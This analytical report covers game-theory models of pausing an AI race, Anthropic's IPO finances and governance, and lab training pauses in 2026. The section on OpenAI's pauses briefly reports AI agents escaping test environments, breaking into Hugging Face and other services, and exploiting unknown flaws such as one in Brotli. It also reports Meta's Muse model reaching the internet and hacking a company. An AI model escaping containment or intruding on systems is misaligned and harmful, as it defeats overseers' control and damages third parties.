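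In Subversion, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if both sides race, but about 6 percent if the leader pauses and the laggard does not. A pause by the laggard alone would reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point. Restraint by one side is therefore worth most when that side is clearly ahead, as with the delay formula. However, Δ is an abstract score, and nobody has worked out how many months correspond to 0.2.

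A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold. At *W* = 0.7 and parity, the threshold is 0.81 for joining a pause and 5.91 for pausing alone. When one state leads, its range for pausing alone also starts lower, but Subversion remains between 0.65 and 2.19.

Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, applied this model to Amodei's first essay on pacing and called it "a Subversion document", because it assumes the laggard will keep going and proposes export controls to close the laggard's window for overtaking. He objects that the laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The model's formulas support his objection, since widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the laggard slightly less willing to join the pause. But the wider gap also makes Subversion much less dangerous. It cuts the laggard's chance of overtaking a pausing leader from 38 to 3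 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from about 6 percent to less than half a percent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, a pausing state keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and without risk, and it can still win the race. This is an idealised form of pacing. If a pause meant stopping, a joint pause would preserve the status quo. Suppose each state values the status quo halfway between victory and defeat. At parity, with *W* = 1, a state would then join a pause if *C* were at least 2.3, up from 1.6. But it would not pause alone at any value of *C*. Its rival would be certain to win and the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent either way, so the state would only give up its own chance of winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same structure, which is why it supports mutual pauses but gives no reason to stop while a rival continues.

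This bleak result assumes that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Suppose the loser still finishes its own system, and that this system also has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the winner's. Two racing states would then create a combined risk of nearly 28 percent, and if one stopped, the risk would fall to 15 percent. Pausing alone would be worthwhile once *C* reached about 2.8. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on whether the first superintelligence would prevent or neutralise later ones, which nobody knows.

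Some risk would also remain during a real pause, for example from existing models. If pausing reduced speed as much as before but left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the thresholds at parity would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 for a joint pause and from 8.9 to 13.8 for pausing alone.

In the formulas, the 15 percent figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. At 30 percent, a state at parity would join a pause once *C* reaches 0.6 but would not pause alone until *C* reaches about 21. At 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2. More dangerous racing therefore makes a state less willing to pause alone. This seems odd, but it follows from the model's assumption that riskier shortcuts are also faster, which need not be true.

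Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. Higher uncertainty favours pausing because the extra speed from racing then has less effect on who wins.

Each state also chooses only once, whereas real governments can stop for a month, see what the other side does and start again. A leader can test a rival's response and still be ahead, as long as its pause is shorter than its lead. Repeated choices also let each side commit to pausing only while the other does. But Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to lose its appeal once further safety work would gain a state less than being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that risks which accumulate along the way, such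 as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

The real competition involves several companies in each country, and the two-state model assumes each government can commit all of its own companies to a pause. Based on the 2013 model, Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain. A later section covers races among many companies.

Finally, *C* matters only as leaders perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived *C* is rising, citing open letters from researchers, polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the new government safety institutes. In one poll they cite, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe. But voters' fears do not determine a president's *C*. According to Sinha, Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay.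 The model also leaves out the possibility that the two governments hold very different beliefs.

### "Better us than them"

The preprint by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025 and reaches a darker conclusion than Roussel and colleagues do. Tan, a finance researcher, looks at the moment when either of two players could deploy AGI. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

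*first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*the other player: −(1 − π)D*

*V* is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the harm from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of the investment. The expected harm, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

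With *I* = 1 and π = 0.85, each player wants to go first once *V* exceeds 1.18. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds 2.9 when *D* is 10, or 18.8 when *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off. This region widens as the danger grows.

The algebra is right, but it compares going first only with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the option of both sides waiting. A state faces the same choice when its rival is certain to race and it cannot win if it pauses, which is why *C* dropped out there too. Tan acknowledges this, saying that he studies a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to race. Whether the cancellation applies to the United States and China therefore depends on whether the other side would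 go ahead regardless.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither player would gain by being first. Tan calculates that for players to wait as long as is best for both together, the loser's share must be (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*). In the example, this is 37.5 percent when *D* is 10 and 48 percent when *D* is 100. Sharing is another way to reduce the winner's advantage, and Roussel and colleagues also find that reducing it helps.

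Tan then lets each player believe that it is safer than its rival. Going first now has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium:

*D(own safety − rival's safety)*

Each safety term is the probability that the player would deploy a safe system, so the formula expresses the argument "better us than them". Suppose a company puts its own probability at 85 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. With *D* = 10, the premium is 1, which covers the whole investment, and the company would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. With *D* = 100, the premium is 10. The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than they trust their competitors. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

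Both sides can claim the premium at once, as they can with Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, and both then deploy sooner. A company that judged its rival safer would have a negative premium and a reason to let the rival go first, but companies rarely argue this in public.

Even a company that really is safer cannot use the premium to justify going as fast as possible. The premium depends on being first, and a company with a three-month lead can use some of those months for precautions and still be first. Those precautions also make its own system safer, which is the source of the expected benefit. "Better us than them" is a reason to stay ahead, but it justifies refusing any delay only when the rival is so close that a delay would give up first place, and companies usually can't tell exactly how close that is.

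### When the rival's lead is the greater danger

People who fear a rival's victory more than they fear not pausing can accept all of this mathematics. Their strongest case is that a Chinese lead in superintelligence would be permanent, that Beijing will not stop, and that Chinese developers would take less care than American ones. If so, *W* is 1, an American pause could not prevent a catastrophe caused by Chinese developers, and the saviour premium counts in favour of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, adds that the loser could not retaliate by building its own system afterwards, and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

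Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons lends this view some support. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire survives as long as its rival also holds fire, and the prospect of retaliation makes striking first more dangerous. A country that waits in Tan's AI race has no such protection, because a rival's mistake would be as deadly to it as its own, and a rival's success would leave it powerless.

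The argument against pausing is strongest if the rival is certain to race. If the rival might also pause, a state has to weigh how likely that is. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, at parity with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause when *C* is 2, 31 percent when *C* is 4, and 13 percent when *C* is 6. Someone who considers catastrophe much worse than defeat can therefore favour a pause while expecting that the rival probably will not pause.

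The limited evidence on China's intentions is mixed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of a pause from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, have pointed to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan doesn't settle what the Chinese government would do if American developers slowed down.

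Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. They argue against racing by changing three payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, which turns it into the trust game. They lower the payoff from racing together from 2 to 1 because haste increases several dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control. Racing also weakens safety research, since a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. They lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They raise the payoff from pausing together from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

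These numbers are judgements, and the last is the easiest to dispute because it assumes that cooperation would work well. Even without it, a joint pause and racing alone would both be worth 3, so racing would no longer be the better choice if the rival paused.

The disagreement over whether a winner could dominate is again a disagreement about *W*. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting *W* at 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because a decisive advantage might require a much larger lead than anyone has, and because a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser would keep its most important means of defence, and *W* would be well below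 1.

A high *W* also creates a danger that the formulas leave out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first. But a state that believed this would also have a strong reason to attack a rival about to succeed. The two-player models treat *W* and the danger of racing as separate quantities. If a bigger prize makes war more likely, raising *W* increases both the incentive to race and the danger of racing, so it no longer clearly favours racing.

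## How competition for investment affects restraint

In the race models above, the reward comes at the end, when someone reaches superintelligence. Real developers also have to fund their work along the way. A company with a better model wins customers, and it buys chips with their payments and with money from investors who expect the growth to continue. With more chips, it can train a better model, which brings in more customers.

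Anthropic's accounts, which it had to disclose when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, show how closely new models, computing spending and investment are linked. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports. The share sale raised $91.6 billion for the company before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

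While demand for AI is growing fast, a developer can apparently have a poor quarter and still expand. In the third quarter of 2026, users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third, which is still fast for three months. Other factors contributed to the slowdown, possibly including the season.

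Older models lose their earning power quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 percent of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers would evidently pay much more for some work than for the rest. A company that pauses can keep selling its existing products, but they face cheaper and better competition each month.

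### What a six-week pause costs

Most of a developer's costs continue during a pause. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. It either cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, roughly $415 billion, or must pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity. Yeni Şafak puts the binding part at $417 billion. Thezvi gives a higher total of about $800 billion, probably because it includes contracts that Anthropic can still cancel or has only planned.

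If Anthropic pauses training when customers want more than it can serve, it can use training chips it has already paid for to answer their requests, and the extra revenue offsets part of the cost of the pause. Staff can also move to other work, but the company still has to pay them.

The table converts published figures into six-week amounts by spreading each figure evenly over the period it covers. The two contracts are part of Anthropic's operating costs, so adding the rows would count them twice.

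| Item | Published figure | Six weeks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, late October | about $81 billion a year | $9.3 billion | Analysts' estimate |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | $7.8 billion | Company figure, unaudited |
| Operating costs, third quarter | $17.5 billion | $8.1 billion | Calculated from unaudited revenue and operating loss |
| SpaceXAI computing contract | $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | $4.3 billion | Contract terms in the prospectus |
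| Amazon computing contract | at least $110 billion over ten years | $1.3 billion | Contract terms in the prospectus |

The contract figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The late October estimate and the operating loss are in *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors.

During the six weeks, existing models bring in nearly enough to cover everything Anthropic spends. The loss comes later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale. If that model would have raised revenue of $81 billion a year by 20 percent, a six-week delay postpones about $1.9 billion. If customers who account for 5 percent of revenue move to a rival during the wait and never return, Anthropic loses about $4 billion every year. Both percentages are guesses, but they show that the permanent loss of customers would soon cost more than the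 delay. The cost of a short pause therefore depends mainly on whether a rival offers something clearly better in the meantime, and it may be very small for a company with a comfortable lead.

Anthropic can also afford to wait. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale brought the total to about $223 billion, ignoring fees and spending since. That would cover all operating costs for more than three years at the third quarter's rate, even without any revenue.

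A year-long pause would be much harder for Anthropic, because it signed its contracts expecting rapid growth. SpaceXAI's capacity was not due to be complete until December, so costs were already set to rise. Anthropic warns that its revenue depends largely on usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

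OpenAI seems to have less room to pause. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and Mint reports that losses have deepened since. A company with losses like these needs to raise money regularly, so a pause shortly before a funding round could be expensive even if customers hardly noticed it. OpenAI still paused in September. Google is better protected than either, because advertising revenue can cover its expenses while an AI project is paused.

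Cloud companies that invest in developers also profit as their suppliers. Google and Amazon also resell Anthropic's models, and payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025. These companies earn more when the developers they invest in buy more computing power, which might make them less willing to support a long pause. Contracts that require payment regardless of use reduce this conflict of interest, because the supplier is still paid during a pause.

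### What developers tell investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. In the risk section, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect model weights from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits.

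It is unclear whether this is the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Both concern pretraining of a new model and involve security, but the one in the prospectus had already lasted over a month in October. If the November announcement extended the earlier delay, investors had known about part of it for five weeks.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in an earlier draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear. The company also described a steady stream of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. But it said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. It did not disclose what it spends on safety, though it had said separately that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one sample week in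 July.

These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen. Companies list risks partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's is still long, at 93 pages compared with about 38 for SpaceX.

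Thezvi thinks the prospectus still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He says the company promises outside evaluators but insists that the rest of its pacing programme must apply across the industry. He also says Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, the company has told shareholders to expect the process that Amodei wants to slow. The delay in November shows that Anthropic will hold back alone to some extent, but six weeks of pretraining is a small part of what Amodei has in mind.

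Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This risk gives investors a selfish reason to support rules for all developers. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies has even more to lose from one company's carelessness, and cares little about which company leads.

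OpenAI has not published a comparable document. It announced a valuation of $852 billion in March, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, but it plans to delay its own listing until 2027. Until then, the public can't see what it tells investors about its pauses or what they ask for in return.

### Who could overrule a pause

Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so a board could defend a pause in AI development as protection against theft, lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Its defense would be weaker if it admitted that the pause would cost shareholders money and was meant only to benefit humanity.

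Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which largely removes that difficulty. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty permits a pause but doesn't require one. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so the public cannot sue to force a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), the duty might lead some investors to value the shares less.

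Anthropic's outside shareholders do not have enough votes to block a pause. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the majority of the board and could replace directors who gave in to investors. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Shareholders who opposed a pause could still sell their shares or sue.

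The same arrangements would also protect the founders if they decided to race. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks serves good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic's freedom to pause therefore depends heavily on its seven founders continuing to want it.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Investors who disliked a pause could not replace the board, but they could refuse to join the next funding round, which is a serious threat to a company with such large losses. Meta has no comparable public duty. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he could continue or refuse a pause even if every other shareholder disagreed.

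A long fall in its share price hurts a company regardless of who controls the votes. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, so such a fall makes it harder to hire and keep researchers. It also makes new capital more expensive. An unpopular pause would probably hurt Anthropic in these ways well before anyone won a lawsuit.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November, after it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the banks' expected range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026). Investors paid it after having more than three weeks to read about the earlier delay and the warnings.

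Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November as news spread that the next model would be late, so on the face of it, investors welcomed the delay. The shares were up about 7.6 percent when MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* recorded the price, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), the rise added around $190 billion to the company's market value.

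But the shares also joined MSCI's stock indices at the close that day, and funds that copy an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins. Berenberg, a bank, had estimated that purchases for all the main indices could exceed $19 billion in the first month (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). About 377 million Anthropic shares, worth roughly $38 billion, were traded on 30 November, so index funds may have made up a good part of the trading.

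Nobody can simply subtract the effect of the funds' buying, because the date was public and other traders could have bought earlier to sell to them. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). There were also rumours of strong November sales, reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and a wider recovery in AI shares.

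The stock was volatile even without news of a delay. It had fallen to $73.85, below the issue price, on 25 November, and it gained another 8.3 percent during trading on 3 December with no new delay (MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*). With swings of that size, a larger gain from other causes could easily have hidden a 5 percent loss caused by the delay.

Amodei published his proposals for a law the same day, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use new models to help build their successors. Investors may have liked the prospect of a rule that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. The price is therefore good evidence only that a six-week delay did not drive investors away.

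### Punishment, reward or advertising

Changes in Anthropic's promises give some support to the view that investors punish restraint. In February 2026, the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy and raised $30 billion (itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that promising to stop alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." He blamed competitors, not investors, but the two are hard to separate when investors are paying the company to keep up. *Warten auf Anthropic-Aktie* (finanzen.ch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's planned meetings with potential investors in September were to cover the effect of a slower pace of new models. This shows that a slower pace was a concern, but not that anyone demanded speed.

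The opposite view is that restraint pays for itself. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year, and businesses of that size have reason to avoid a supplier whose models break into other people's computers. Losing researchers who joined because of Anthropic's caution would also be costly, since the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or one for every $6.6 million of annual revenue. Insurers could charge careful developers less, though there is little public evidence that any pause has lowered a premium. These benefits are plausible, but Anthropic hasn't shown that they exceed what it gives up.

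A more cynical explanation is that warnings of danger are a form of advertising, because calling a model a possible threat to humanity implies that it is very capable. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic published a report about AI building itself and preserving the option to slow down three days after filing its draft listing papers in June. The company offered to pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same, so the offer required no sacrifice at the time.

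The timing of the warnings suggests a financial motive but proves little. Anthropic was raising money or preparing to list for most of 2026, so almost any warning would have come close to a financial event. If the warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, the prospectus should have been the most dramatic document of all, but Thezvi complained that it was unusually tame. The warnings could still be aimed at customers, recruits or politicians.

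The November delay is some evidence that Anthropic means its warnings, since it was not conditional on what rivals did. But if investors rewarded the delay with a higher share price, it cost Anthropic little, and is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint became expensive. The claim that Anthropic profits from caution and the claim that its caution is a sacrifice therefore partly undermine each other.

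Better evidence would come from several pauses at different companies, announced on days without index changes or other big news, with each share price compared against those of similar companies. Customers' spending would be even more informative. The loop leaves much more room for restraint if large customers stay after a rival releases a better model than if they leave for good. Bond prices could also help, because bondholders gain little from exceptional growth but lose heavily if the company defaults. Anthropic's bonds are rated just below investment grade. If they fell after a pause, that would suggest investors were worried about the company's ability to repay its debt as well as its competitive position.

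Some of this evidence may arrive soon, though the share price will be harder to interpret for a while after 15 December, when existing shareholders can start selling up to 303 million more shares. Amodei has left open a further delay in January if the safety work isn't ready. Outsiders would learn more from a second postponement than from the first, especially if a competitor had taken the lead by then.

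## What happened when companies held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training runs, withheld finished models and limited their own use of new ones. Most of the dates below come from the companies.

| What the company held back | When | What continued | Rivals meanwhile | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to 9 June | Internal use, access for about forty companies | Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | Launch dates are public, the February date is not |
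| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models near release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller runs, other research, sales | Meta pressed on | None known |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement-learning run | Start undisclosed, to 28 August | Same | Same | None known |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Sales | Claude Opus 5.5 | Two outside groups reviewed safeguards but not the fixes |
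| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, open-ended | Training, from 1 October | Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone can see whether it is on sale |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January or later | Sales, other research | Gemini 4 Neon, MiniMax M4 | Nobody outside saw the original schedule |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, open-ended | Sales of existing models | Same | Anyone can see what is on sale |
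| Anthropic: use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Safety work, use of older models | Same | None announced |

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before it offered one to the general public. Staff could use a version from 24 February, and the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model for wider use up to then, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic would probably have spent the first six weeks on testing and preparation anyway, so only about nine weeks of the delay were clearly a choice.

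In the meantime, Anthropic's employees kept using Mythos, and around forty companies had access through a limited programme. An unauthorised group also gained access through a contractor on the day of the announcement (Tech Trenches). Some limits remained after June. The US government cleared Mythos itself for some American companies on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), so by then the decision was apparently no longer Anthropic's alone.

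Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of hacking. Its security team had found that Mythos could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when asked to. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, adds two commercial motives. Mythos was expensive to run at a time when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products, and a model that the public can't query is harder for Chinese competitors to distil. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that a shortage of chips may also have contributed, and notes that Anthropic's chat service had been available only 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days. To the extent that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone, the nine weeks were not restraint.

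Anthropic used the time to build stronger safeguards against hacking, and its partners could look for flaws in their own software before criminals had a comparable tool. At first, outsiders had little independent evidence of what Mythos could do, because most early accounts came from Anthropic and those partners.

Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, the day after the Mythos announcement, but it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below a Claude model already on sale, so it did not fill the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, did much more to fill it, and is level with Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic had started selling a model as capable as Fable 5 on 7 April, it would have been 16 days ahead of OpenAI instead of 47 days behind.

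This supports Amodei's claim, quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The comparison is rough, since Fable 5 may have been better than anything Anthropic could have sold in April. Mythos's lead also varied by subject. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos scored 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two were only about two points apart on a mathematics olympiad.

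Chinese developers took longer to catch up. In October Anthropic said that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after it announced one. Defenders with early access had that long to prepare.

Withholding a model because of its potential dangers goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI kept back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. Amodei, who led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, whose policy team devised the staged release and defended it in public, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI eventually released the full model's weights to the public, whereas Anthropic kept control of Mythos's weights and offered the public a version with safeguards.

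### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and OpenAI says it restarted on 28 August. The hold lasted at least ten days, but its full length is unknown. OpenAI would not tell The Guardian when the slowdown had begun, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

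Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or any customer-facing product. But it stopped much of the work on Astra, its next flagship model, until teams could move that work to systems that met new security requirements.

OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing some of its frontier training (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). In July, its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Early results also suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy.

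Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That chip shortage came after Astra's launch, so it gives sceptics little reason to attribute OpenAI's August pause in training to a lack of chips as well.

During the two weeks, OpenAI tightened security in its research environments, attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its head of safety, Mia Glaese, said things were still very far from normal. No outside group is known to have checked how much training stopped. Astra was nevertheless on the market in early September.

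Rivals did not visibly slow down. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* sums up Meta's attitude but does not measure how fast Meta was training. Meta also had trouble that month, when its Muse model got onto the internet during a security test and hacked another company.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September. Customers evidently kept their access, since the company mentions only internal use.

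OpenAI paused training after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways, some of which relied on previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They have now done so (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). This is one of the few cases in which a company's work during a pause demonstrably helped people outside the company, though OpenAI could have run the same exercise without stopping its training.

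Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. The release cannot have been a response to it, because the model must have been nearly finished by then.

Lotz reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, about a quarter of the month and a half that separated GPT-5.5 Pro from Fable 5. OpenAI could have lost first place because of the pause only if a competitor was already very close behind.

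OpenAI did not announce that it had restarted until 23 October, three weeks after it had done so. A competitor that had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks longer than its promise required.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour (KTVU). OpenAI resumed training its frontier models three days later, so the halt kept GPT-6.1 from customers without stopping work on its successors. This kind of restraint is the easiest to check because anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but outsiders can't see how much OpenAI uses GPT-6.1 internally.

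Competitors released or updated several models while GPT-6.1 was withheld. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost about Amodei's essay. Free Press Journal also counts four, but over about seven weeks. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

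### Anthropic's autumn delays

In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if the safety work was not ready. It said it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

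Amodei announced the pause in general releases on 30 November, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, so the pause either began after that release or does not apply to updates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the launch setbacks "costly delays".

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on later ones probably delays that research by much less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10 percent faster, the wait sets them back 1.4 days. The delay would grow if each new model sped up research by much more than the last. Security and alignment work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and the company decides what counts as safety work.

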